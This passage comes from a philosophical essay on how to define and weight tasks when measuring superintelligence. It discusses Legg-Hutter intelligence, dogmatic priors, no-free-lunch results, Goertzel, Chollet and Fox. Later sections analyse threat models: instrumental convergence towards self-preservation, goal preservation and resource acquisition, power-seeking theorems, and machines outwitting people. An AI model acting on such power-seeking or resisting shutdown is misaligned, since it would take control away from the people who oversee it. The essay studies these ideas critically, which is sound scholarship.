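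Someone who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 500. A shorter program may exist, and ruling that out would mean running every shorter program, including some that may never finish. The estimated weight of an environment can therefore only go up as people find shorter programs.

Legg and Hutter regard this as a problem for tests of intelligence rather than a reason to change the definition. They suggest generating environments at random and weighting each by the length of its program, or replacing K with a measure that also counts running time, which makes it computable. This defence is reasonable, since many useful quantities cannot be measured exactly.

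The choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, is a more serious problem. It is much like choosing a programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, while another might need thousands. Any such machine can imitate any other by first running a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of the translator. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long file, but it can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, because the weights are powers of two.

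In the three-family example, two bits are enough. Suppose that in one language the shortest description of nursing is one bit longer than those of mathematics and programming, which are equally long. The weights are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : ½, or 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the system beats the humans by 0.76 to 0.70. In another language, the description of nursing is one bit shorter than the others. The ratio is now 1 : 1 : 2, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the system loses by 0.55 to 0.70. (Real descriptions would be far longer, but only the differences in length matter here.)

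Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They hope that limiting the choice to simple machines will keep the effect small, at least for highly intelligent agents. Yet in the same list of properties they write that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". Hibbard (2011) showed in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure needs some constraint on the reference machine to be unbiased.

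### Rigging the measure

Hutter later helped show how bad the problem can get, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper explains that many researchers had not worried about the choice of reference machine because it makes little difference to a system that only predicts a sequence of bits. For such a system, a poor set of starting weights causes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence corrects them. But an agent that acts may never see that evidence. For example, someone who believes that a certain mushroom is deadly will not eat it, and so will never find out that it is harmless.

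Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing an environment for any computable policy, however foolish. The environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever deviates, it gives no further reward. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight, and they call the resulting weighting a "dogmatic prior". An AIXI agent that uses this prior has no reason to deviate unless it already expects almost no reward from following the policy. The environment looks exactly like a normal one while the agent follows the policy, so nothing the agent observes can show that deviating would be safe.

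In one example, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and earns a reward for each correct prediction. The policy imposed on it gets only a third of the bits right. AIXI follows that policy and so does worse than guessing by coin toss, which would get about half of them right.

If the examiner and AIXI use different reference machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Changing only the examiner's machine can also ruin AIXI's score. The examiner gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores close to 0, while agents that start differently score close to 1. For any computable policy, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

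The theorems show only that terrible weightings exist, and sensible ones might still agree with each other. No sensible person would choose a reference machine that gives most of the weight to a world that punishes a single disobedient act for eternity. But to exclude such absurd machines from the definition, one needs a general criterion for what makes a machine absurd, and nobody has found one. One attempt was to imagine jumping at random between reference machines, with jumps more likely where the translator is short, and to look for the machines where one would spend the most time in the long run. It failed because no stable long-run pattern exists.

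Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and some ordinary one can imitate each other with short translators. This does not clearly exclude the dogmatic machines. If AIXI is to obey whenever it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward, the translator in one direction needs only about 10 bits. The length of the other translator depends partly on the length of the policy's description, and "do nothing" is very short. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary.

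Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. The score is still objective in a limited sense, because two people who agree on the reference machine must agree on which agent does better. The same is true of the mathematics, programming and nursing example once they agree on the weights. But a weight of 0.2 for nursing is easy to recognise as a judgement about nursing, whereas similar judgements are harder to see in a reference machine because they are buried in the details of a programming language.

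Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the problem to the gap between the agent and the world. AIXI interprets its experience through one machine while the examiner scores it through another, so it can perform brilliantly by its own interpretation but not by the examiner's. Bennett instead describes the agent as part of its environment, with no interpreter in between, and replaces simplicity with "weakness", which reflects how many tasks a model can help to complete. This approach is computable because it assumes a finite description of the world, and in Bennett's experiments preferring weak models worked much better than preferring short ones. It may well be a better way to learn, but it is less clear that it removes the choice of weights, because counting tasks requires a list of possible tasks and gives each one equal weight.

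### Why equal weights leave no winner

Superintelligence is impossible if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose that each day is either sunny or rainy, and a forecaster who has seen three days must predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day records, all given the same weight. Any three days of weather leave two possible records, one ending in sun and the other in rain, so every rule for predicting the fourth day is right in exactly 8 of the 16 cases. A rule that predicts more of the same does well when the weather is steady, but it loses just as much when the weather changes. A superintelligence would therefore do no better on average than an experienced meteorologist or a coin toss.

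Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known one in 1997. It concerns optimisation, the search for the best option among many. They proved that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight.

Some critics took this to mean that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it does not weight all environments equally. They are right, but this means the measure can rank agents only because its weights favour some environments over others. Hibbard adapted the measure to finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states, and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version.

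We can infer little from the theorems about whether a machine could outperform people in the real world. Most of the sequences that an equal weighting includes have no pattern, whereas real weather, for example, has fronts and seasons. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so the problems that matter in it are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible problems.

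No system can avoid the question of weighting by beating every other system in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every such environment and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, one can build an environment that leads them to the point where their actions first differ, then gives the weaker agent full reward forever and the stronger one nothing. Even an agent that does nothing beats AIXI in some environments. A definition that requires a machine to beat people at everything can therefore only work with a limited list of tasks.

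### Tasks that people care about

In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2021) keeps the form of the Legg-Hutter measure but lets the examiner choose the weights. He also separates the environment from the goal, which the original measure combines. One set of weights, ν, covers environments, and another, γ, sets how much each goal counts in a given environment. An agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" is its average success under both sets of weights, over periods of time that suit each goal. In a hospital, for example, keeping patients alive could have a large weight and winning at chess a small one.

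With suitable weights, this becomes a measure of performance on human-relevant tasks, but it no longer gives one answer. Two examiners who choose different values of ν and γ can rank the same agents differently without either being mistaken. Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, describes the change as using "some relevant probability distribution" of environments, where "relevant" serves much the same purpose as "of interest" in Bostrom's definition. He also doubts that success at earning rewards is very informative about minds far above the human level, which might not seek rewards at all. That matters less here, because a comparison with humans measures only how well the machine does things people want done.

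One of Goertzel's two further measures, the efficient version, divides success by the resources the agent used. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time with 10 units of computing scores 0.09, and one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time with 2 units scores 0.3. Legg and Hutter reject this as a measure of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. They have a point about the word "intelligence", but the efficient measure is still useful to anyone who pays for computing.

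The other measure, "intellectual breadth", is how evenly an agent spreads its success across different situations. It uses entropy, which is highest when the spread is perfectly even. With equal weights and equal resources, the humans in the three-family example have a breadth of 1.58 bits and the system 1.37. An agent that scored 0.1 in all three families would also have 1.58 bits, so breadth doesn't measure how good an agent is. Reporting breadth next to the average would at least warn readers that strong results in two families may hide a weak one.

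Chollet goes further and argues that human tasks are the only sensible place to start. He says human intelligence is specialised, even though it seems general to us, and compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and so seems able to do anything physical, but would die almost at once on Venus or in the deep ocean. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can pack flat shapes together well and solid shapes less well, but they can't do it in four dimensions.

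This suggests another reason to leave out problems that no one cares about. If finding long routes and packing four-dimensional boxes were given much weight, a few lines of code would be superhuman at a large share of all tasks.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's ambition to place every kind of mind on a single absolute scale. For him, intelligence always relates to a scope, meaning a range of tasks, and human-relevant tasks are the only scope that researchers can "meaningfully approach and assess". The gain is that they can write such tests, give them to people and machines, and check whether the results predict anything useful. They lose the ability to compare a person with an octopus or an alien on neutral terms. Chollet also admits that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". And choosing a scope settles only part of the weighting. It gives zero to everything outside,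 but it does not decide how much nursing should count compared with mathematics. (He measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high score on his scale would not by itself show that a machine outperforms anyone.)

Genewein and colleagues consider a similar restriction, to tasks of "current and future human interest". It could be a hard cut-off, which ignores all other tasks, or a soft weighting, which makes them count less. They say that a hard cut-off would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

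AIXI uses the weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. In the original version, every computable environment has some weight, so if AIXI is in one of them, it considers the true environment possible from the start and learns to predict how much reward its behaviour will bring. After a hard cut-off, every environment off the list has a weight of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. The guarantee therefore no longer holds if the agent meets a problem that nobody thought to include, such as repairing software if the list was drawn up in 1900.

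With a cut-off, AIXI also no longer marks the limit of what a machine could achieve. Genewein and colleagues point out that a more specialised learning method may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is sure to outperform such a method eventually only as the set becomes broader, provided that both have learned from the same data.

A soft weighting avoids the problem with zeros. An examiner could put 99 per cent of the weight on tasks of human interest and spread the remaining 1 per cent over everything computable. Leike and Hutter show that such a mixture still counts as universal, so AIXI keeps its guarantee about predicting the results of its own behaviour. But they built the dogmatic prior the same way, by mixing in one favoured environment. A soft weighting can therefore favour nursing, or obedience to a foolish policy, without breaking any formal rule, and the examiner has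 to supply the reason for preferring nursing.

The hard cut-off is probably acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether a machine outperforms people at what people do, because AIXI's guarantees don't directly help with that comparison. The guarantees matter more to a theorist who wants to know how far beyond the human level a machine could go.

### The argument that every weighting is arbitrary

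Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the search for the right weights is hopeless. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. To measure this as one number, an examiner must divide all goals and environments into types, weight the types, score a system on each, and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no natural way to choose or weight the types, which are very numerous on any reasonable count. A final score of, say, 3.56 would look precise but would mostly reflect the examiner's decisions.

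They also mention that the examiner must choose a rule for combining the scores, which is easy to overlook. An examiner who wants serious incompetence in one family to pull the total down sharply might use the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the system's ordinary average was 0.76, enough to beat the humans. Its geometric mean with the same weights is 0.9^0.8 × 0.2^0.2, or about 0.67, which is not enough. Two examiners who give nursing the same weight could therefore disagree about whether the system beats the humans.

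The choice of weights would matter little if all abilities rose and fell together. A system that was 0.2 ahead in every family would be 0.2 ahead under any weights. People's scores on different mental tests do tend to rise and fall together, which is one reason a single IQ score is somewhat useful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this pattern holds across different kinds of minds. A language model with an above-average IQ score may lack abilities that a person with that score would usually have. They add that seeing objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of intelligence and has no obvious connection to solving word puzzles.

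They also object to restricting the list to human tasks, because this treats what our species happens to be good at as the standard for intelligence in general. By that reasoning, a dolphin could call people stupid because they cannot communicate by echolocation. They argue that attempts to avoid this bias with a neutral list of all tasks would either fail or produce many equally plausible lists. The trouble Leike and Hutter found with reference machines supports this argument.

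The charge of bias is somewhat persuasive as a criticism of "general intelligence", but much less so against a definition of superintelligence that openly mentions humans. Someone can ask whether machines will outperform nurses at nursing without claiming that all minds should be judged by how well they nurse.

The objection that the weights are arbitrary is harder to answer, but it doesn't show that the measure is meaningless. Inflation figures also depend on weights. A pensioner who spends heavily on heating and a student who spends heavily on rent face different price rises, and statisticians could defend several baskets of goods. When all prices double, the cost of every basket doubles. Different baskets give different results when some prices rise and others fall, which is also when a single figure is least informative.

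### Ahead under every reasonable weighting

This suggests a reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. A definition of superintelligence does not need a single correct weighting if the system is ahead under all the reasonable ones. In the clearest case, the system wins every family of tasks, as in the proof at the start of this section. It then ranks first under any way of combining the scores in which doing better on every family raises the total, including the geometric mean.

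Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not seem to deny that such a system is conceivable. They write that a superintelligence would have no significant intellectual deficits compared with humans, and their main doubt is whether anyone will build one. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture from people. That may be true of many systems, including today's uneven ones, but a different architecture does not guarantee that people will keep an advantage. A machine that scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.75 in the three families would have a very uneven profile and would still beat humans who scored 0.7 in each, because even its lowest score is higher than theirs.

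If the examiner divides the tasks finely enough, people will almost certainly outperform the machine on at least one, perhaps calming a frightened child before an injection. One such loss would not disqualify the machine under the weaker requirement, which is to be ahead under every *reasonable* weighting, because few people would give that task 60 per cent of the total.

But people can still disagree about which weights are reasonable. Take the original system, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If everyone agrees that nursing deserves a weight between 0.1 and 0.25, the system's lowest possible total is 0.725, and it stays ahead of the humans across that range. If some people make a good case for 0.3, its lowest total is 0.69 and it no longer qualifies. The limits of a range are easier to agree on than an exact weight, since people who would never agree on a figure for nursing may well agree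 that 0.9 is too high. They still have to use their judgement to set those limits, because no theorem determines them.

Even when a machine beats humans on every kind of problem, the size of its lead depends on the weights. The machine that scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.75 has a lead that ranges from about 0.05, if nearly all the weight is on nursing, to about 0.29, if nearly all of it is on mathematics. It might therefore meet Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" standard with one set of weights but not with another. The reply also doesn't establish how to rank two machines that each beat all humans but have different strengths.

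When a system beats the best humans on some families of problems but loses to them on others, the most informative result is the set of weights that would put it ahead overall. An examiner could publish the three scores and state that the system's weighted average is higher than that of the best humans if nursing counts for less than two sevenths. A reader who thinks nursing deserves half the weight could then see that the system falls short by their standard.

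## Whether the weighting should be the superintelligence's own

In all the examples so far, people have chosen the weights. This could be a mistake if the aim is to find out how powerful a machine is. Suppose an AI runs a seabed mining business. To succeed, it needs to understand geology, pumps and contract law, and its inability to calm a frightened child doesn't affect the business. A definition that lowered its score for being bad at nursing would underrate its power.

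One can turn this into an argument with three premises:

1. The definition of superintelligence should pick out what makes such a system powerful.
2. A system's power depends on how well it solves the problems it meets in pursuing its own goals.
3. Those problems may be distributed very differently from human ones.

If all of this is true, the weights should depend on the system's own problems rather than on human concerns, an approach called the "own weighting" below.

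Parts of the argument have been published. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who considers an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve "what it wants, given what it has perceived". Arbital's concept of instrumental efficiency also evaluates an agent by its own goals. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. But the paper weights tasks by their importance, which seems to mean importance to people, so it does not base the weights on the machine's goals.

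The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the two sets of problems will differ much in the near future. It predicts that users will neglect systems that are "insufficiently accurate in the domains that matter". Companies build AI to do work that customers pay for, so most of the problems a commercial system meets come from people. A system that pursued a goal of its own for years might meet quite different problems.

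### Three meanings of "prior"

An examiner testing ship's pilots might give half the marks for handling storms and half for handling fog. A pilot may expect storms on 5 per cent of her voyages and fog on 30 per cent. She may also care far more about mistakes in storms, which can sink the ship, than about mistakes in fog, which usually only delay it. People use the word "prior" for the examiner's weights, for the pilot's beliefs about how often each problem will arise, and sometimes for how much she cares about each.

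An agent's own weighting has to combine how often a problem arises with how much it matters to that agent. If the pilot's expectations are accurate and a mistake in a storm matters 12 times as much as one in fog, storms count for 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and fog for 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Storms should then carry two thirds of the marks.

An agent's beliefs alone would be a bad guide to the weights. If someone wrongly thinks that storms never happen, a test weighted by her beliefs would contain no storms, and she could get full marks and still drown in one. Similarly, an AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior behaves perfectly by its own prior and still does worse than guessing. The link between power and solving one's own problems is therefore plausible only if the weights reflect how often those problems really arise.

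The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, suggested that a prior might express caring rather than belief. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. In standard decision theory, an agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

Σ p(w) × u(a, w), summed over every possible world w.

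A possible world is a complete way things could go, p is its weight, and u is the utility of the action's result in that world, meaning how good the result is. Only the product of p and u affects the choice. Suppose an agent gives two worlds weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If we change both weights to 0.5 and multiply every utility in the first world by 1.6 and every utility in the second by 0.4, the products stay the same, so the agent makes the same choices.

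Dai considers four readings of p. It could express beliefs about which possible world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, how real each world is, or how much one cares about each. All four have the problem that the starting weights should represent total ignorance, yet any definite choice contains information that must have come from somewhere. Weighting worlds by simplicity, for instance, requires choosing a reference machine. Dai leans towards the last reading because an arbitrary belief is a defect, while people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

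A commenter objected that people could then simply care about the worlds where their wishes come true. Dai replied by asking whether someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would spend all their money on lottery tickets. If not, they presumably already care more about simple, orderly worlds. *what does probability really mean*, a 2022 post, says that many people seem to prefer the caring interpretation, though its author has reservations.

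If Dai is right, a machine's starting weights are part of its values and cannot be incorrect, but that does not support using them in a definition. A machine that cared only about worlds where perpetual motion is possible would spend its time in our world building perpetual motion engines that don't run. It might be doing everything right by its own weights, but it would have very little power.

### A thermostat, two copies and a puzzle machine

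Suppose that keeping a room at 20 degrees counts as a thermostat's goal. The thermostat's own weighting then gives all the weight to temperature control. The thermostat keeps the room within half a degree day and night, and no person with a stove and a window could do as well for a month. It therefore outperforms all humans at everything that matters under its own weighting.

Someone who favours the superintelligence's own weighting could reply that a thermostat also meets other problems, such as a broken boiler, a tenant who turns the dial, or an unpaid gas bill. It cannot deal with any of these, so its score should be low. This is the more sensible way to read the argument, but it makes the score depend on the thermostat's surroundings. In a building with a reliable boiler and a good caretaker, these problems rarely arise, so the thermostat's score is nearly perfect again.

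Using the system's own weighting also risks making the definition trivial, because any behaviour is ideal for some goal. A stone, for example, is perfect at staying where it is. One could exclude such cases by requiring that the goal be much easier to describe than to achieve, so that any program that did equally well would have to be much longer than the goal's description or need far more computation. The thermostat would then get no credit, because the rule "turn on the heating below 20 degrees" is about as short as the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees". Chess programs would pass, since the rules of chess fit on a page and strong play takes a lot of calculation. If winning at chess is all that counts for them, they would still be superintelligent, but nobody uses the word that way without a qualifier.

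Two copies of the same system can also get different verdicts. Suppose the system scores 0.95 in chemistry and 0.5 in persuasion, and the best humans score 0.7 in both. One copy has the goal of inventing better batteries, which puts 80 per cent of the weight on chemistry, so its total is 0.86, above the humans' 0.7. The other has the goal of winning elections, which puts 80 per cent of the weight on persuasion, so its total is 0.59, below the humans' 0.7. Swapping their goals would swap the verdicts without changing either copy's abilities.

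If we accept this result because the battery copy is more likely to achieve its goal, then the score measures how well a system's abilities suit its goals. A system could therefore raise its score by adopting easier goals.

Using the machine's own weighting also weakens the comparison with humans. If the examiner grades everyone on their own goals, a hermit who wants only a hut and quiet may score 1 and beat a machine that is trying to reach another galaxy. If the examiner instead grades humans on the machine's goals, the scale changes with each machine, so nobody could rank two machines with different goals or say whether this year's systems are better than last year's. The human weighting may be arbitrary, but it is the same for the battery copy, the election copy and the people.

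Finally, a machine could be superb at enormous abstract puzzles that no human wants solved, and useless at everything else. Its skill would count for nothing under the human-relevant definition. If tasks were weighted by the machine's own goals, it would be superintelligent, provided that solving these puzzles was its goal. Many people would have some sympathy for the second verdict, because the puzzles may be harder than anything a person has ever solved.

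The puzzle machine has plenty of power in the sense of being able to achieve its own goals, but none in the sense of being able to change the world that others live in. The argument for using the superintelligence's own weighting needs both senses. Its claim that a definition should pick out powerful systems is attractive because people worry about machines that could change their world, which is power in the second sense. Its claim that power depends on solving one's own problems is most clearly true of power in the first sense.

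There is also a practical argument for a human weighting, which is that lawmakers and forecasters mostly care about the things people do. A machine's skill at puzzles nobody wants solved is irrelevant to someone planning a hospital's staffing. This argument is convincing for most uses of the definition, but it is weaker for judging danger, because a dangerous machine's success would depend on the problems in its way, whether or not people find them interesting.

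### Problems that most goals share

The lack of a common scale would matter less if most goals raised the same problems. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom made it well known, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists the usual candidates: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, keeping options open, thinking better, and gaining resources and information. A machine that has been switched off cannot invent batteries or win elections. Both copies in the example would also need money and would do better if they could predict how customers, voters and regulators will react.

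Suppose these shared problems carry 60 per cent of the weight for both copies, and the system scores 0.8 on them while the best humans score 0.7. The remaining 40 per cent is divided between chemistry and persuasion as before. The battery copy's total is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.86, or about 0.82, and the election copy's is about 0.72. Both copies outscore the humans, and the election copy continues to do so as long as the shared problems carry more than about 52 per cent of the weight.

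So the answer depends on how much goals overlap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's version of the idea combines the claim that certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

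The superintelligence's own weighting depends on the claim about what agents pursue, because it counts only the problems that a system actually meets. A system that never tries to get rich does not face the problems of getting rich. But this weighting does not depend on the much stronger claim that Thorstad mainly attacks, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Two systems can both face the problem of paying for electricity without either of them seeking that much power.

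Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove that most goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified example of their method, an agent can shut down for good, or it can enter a room with three possible states and stay in whichever it values most. The examiner assigns four different values to the four outcomes in every possible arrangement. Shutdown has the highest value in only a quarter of the arrangements, so the other three quarters favour staying on. In the actual theorems, which cover far more complicated environments, at least as many arrangements favour an option with more possibilities as favour one with fewer.

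Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one describes shutdown. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland in three quarters of the arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would presumably regard the nine states as much the same, and Thorstad has some sympathy for that answer. But if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state either. Dividing cooking into ten families raises the same difficulty.

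He also doubts that shuffled goals reveal much about a particular agent. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if it would have done something else with its values rearranged. Training does not produce goals by shuffling them, so to predict what real systems will do, we would need to know how it does produce them.

Tarsney is more sympathetic and concludes that the idea contains "at least an element of truth". His framework represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and its goals as a utility function over the final outcomes. If one position offers every prospect that another does, plus some extras, it is at least as good for every possible goal, since the agent can ignore the extras. Usually, though, each position offers something the other lacks. For example, a chemistry laboratory is more useful to the battery copy than to the election copy,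 which would benefit more from a seat in parliament. Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options, so predicting a choice often requires knowing the agent's final goals.

He expects the idea to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because someone who controlled almost everything could have both the laboratory and the seat in parliament. But the idea is little help with the ordinary systems an examiner would mostly be grading.

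Instrumental convergence therefore supports a list of shared problems fairly well, but not any particular weighting of them. An AI that aims to finish one proof by Friday and then stop has little use for extra resources, and a thermostat has none. Ambitious goals that take decades probably overlap much more, but nobody has measured the shared part to see whether it reaches 52 per cent.

If machines with different goals mostly face the same problems, there is less reason to abandon the human weighting. People also have to stay alive, earn money and predict each other, so a list of human-relevant tasks already includes most of those shared problems. If the machines mostly face other problems, the common scale is lost. The superintelligence's own weighting is most useful between these extremes, where it gives a reason to count strategy, persuasion and the control of resources more heavily than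 cooking when judging a machine's power.

### When goals conflict

In *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, Joshua Fox's criterion is whether an AI can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs. As a weighting, this puts all the weight on contests between people and the machine, and none on problems that only one side cares about. Fox had earlier defined superintelligence as far outdoing humans in all areas, and he calls that definition a useful shortcut. A score on the Legg-Hutter measure would not satisfy him, even if someone could calculate it, because it would only show that a machine was smarter than people by that measure.

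This weighting handles the earlier cases fairly well. The thermostat fails because anyone can unscrew it from the wall. The puzzle machine fails too, unless its skill turns out to be useful for something like breaking codes. The two copies get the same score, provided that the examiner asks what each *could* do in a conflict. (Fox's requirement of motivation would separate them again.)

A commenter on Fox's essay thought that most AI would never enter such a contest. In the commenter's example, a program that designs aircraft finds the wing that performs best in a fluid simulator, and its goal concerns nothing outside the computer. This program might be superintelligent by its own weighting, but it would score zero on Fox's criterion if it could only design wings.

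The criterion still requires someone to choose weights, because conflicts vary as much as other problems do. A chess program beats humans at chess but cannot stop them from unplugging it. The examiner has to decide how much weight to give chess, lawsuits, propaganda and sabotage, and what resources each side starts with.

The contest weighting also leaves out most of the good that a machine could do. Fox notes that a helpful AI and a harmful one can have the same architecture and differ only in their goals, and that specialised systems could do a great deal of good without being general. A machine that found a cure for every cancer but that a child could trick would do badly in contests, though it might matter more to people than any earlier machine. For judging whether people could keep control, however, the contest weighting seems better than either of the others, because it leaves out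 tasks that interest only humans, such as cookery, and puzzles that interest only the machine.

### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk to humanity's survival, switches between two ideas of intelligence. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, which Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

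They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The claim about losing control concerns *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater, as in Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest". The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. General intelligence roughly matches the human weighting, and instrumental intelligence roughly matches the superintelligence's own weighting. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

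Müller and Cannon argue that using general intelligence throughout makes the orthogonality thesis doubtful. A person raised to value only counting grains of sand could think about that goal and reject it, so a far more capable intellect should be able to do the same. The claim about losing control becomes doubtful if instrumental intelligence is used throughout instead. Go programs already surpass people at achieving their given goal, but they threaten nobody because they process nothing beyond the game.

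To become dangerous, a program would have to think beyond the game and notice, for example, that it needs electricity to win. Müller and Cannon compare this with the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, and a general, who decides which battles matter and may choose to lose one. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. The usual story is that it can realise that it "cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it could realise the first but not the second.

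In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that all intelligence is instrumental, and that both premises can use this one notion. He distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it. But if the machine takes "better" to mean "wins more games of Go", and keeping the promise doesn't affect its results, then the statement that keeping the promise is better is false by the machine's standard. More intelligence would then make the machine less likely to accept the statement, just as it makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

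Häggström gives a similar account of why a machine would rarely change its final goal. Suppose a machine that maximises the number of paperclips considers switching to the protection of ecosystems. It would judge the switch by its current goal, and since switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, it would keep that goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine switched, and promised to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, the machine would switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

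This answer assumes that no moral truth could change the machine's mind. Häggström concedes that his defence fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. Even if they do, he adds, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured their survival. Bostrom discusses a morality that might not favour it. On this view, a machine should convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure, and human brains produce less than the same matter could in another form.

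Thorstad offers a small piece of evidence for the other side. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. So a system can interpret a badly worded goal in light of other things people value. The exchange is weak evidence about what a system would do with real laboratories, since Häggström's paperclip machine could give the same reasons if that helped it make paperclips.

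On the question of definition, Häggström's reply works if one distinguishes ability from motivation. Ethics is a domain of human interest, so the human weighting requires a superintelligence to be good at ethical reasoning. A machine could explain better than any philosopher why killing is wrong, and still not care. Häggström is therefore consistent when he uses Bostrom's human-weighted definition to show that the machine can reflect on its goals, and the machine's own goals to predict what it will do afterwards.

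But Müller and Cannon are right that the argument needs a single definition of superintelligence, and that definition could not use the superintelligence's own weighting. If it did, chess programs would count as superintelligent, and so would thermostats if the extra condition about simple goals were dropped. The claim that a superintelligence would be out of human control would then be false, because people switch these machines off every day.

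## Reaching superhuman results indirectly, through self-improvement or tools

The comparisons so far have counted only what a system achieves directly, so the mathematics system gets no credit for the cooking robot it might build. A definition that also counts indirect achievements must be worded carefully, because a loose one would give credit to a thermostat too.

### Direct and indirect reach

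Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms. One of them, speed superintelligence, works like a human mind but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Its speed would help less with work that depends on the physical world, because physical events would seem very slow to it. A teacup falling from a table would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor.

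A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing group. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times the Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. (In 1998 he had excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition. The newer category has room for groups, but existing ones fall far short of it.)

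A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and cleverer than people by at least as much as people are cleverer than chimpanzees or dolphins. It might have talents that no person has, just as people have complex language and chimpanzees do not.

The three forms differ in which problems they can solve directly. Speed helps most with long chains of sequential steps, and numbers help with work that a group can divide. Quality may solve problems that neither of the others can. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this chapter of the book, suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. Someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner. A group can draw on different kinds of knowledge, but one fast mind could also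 try different approaches in turn.

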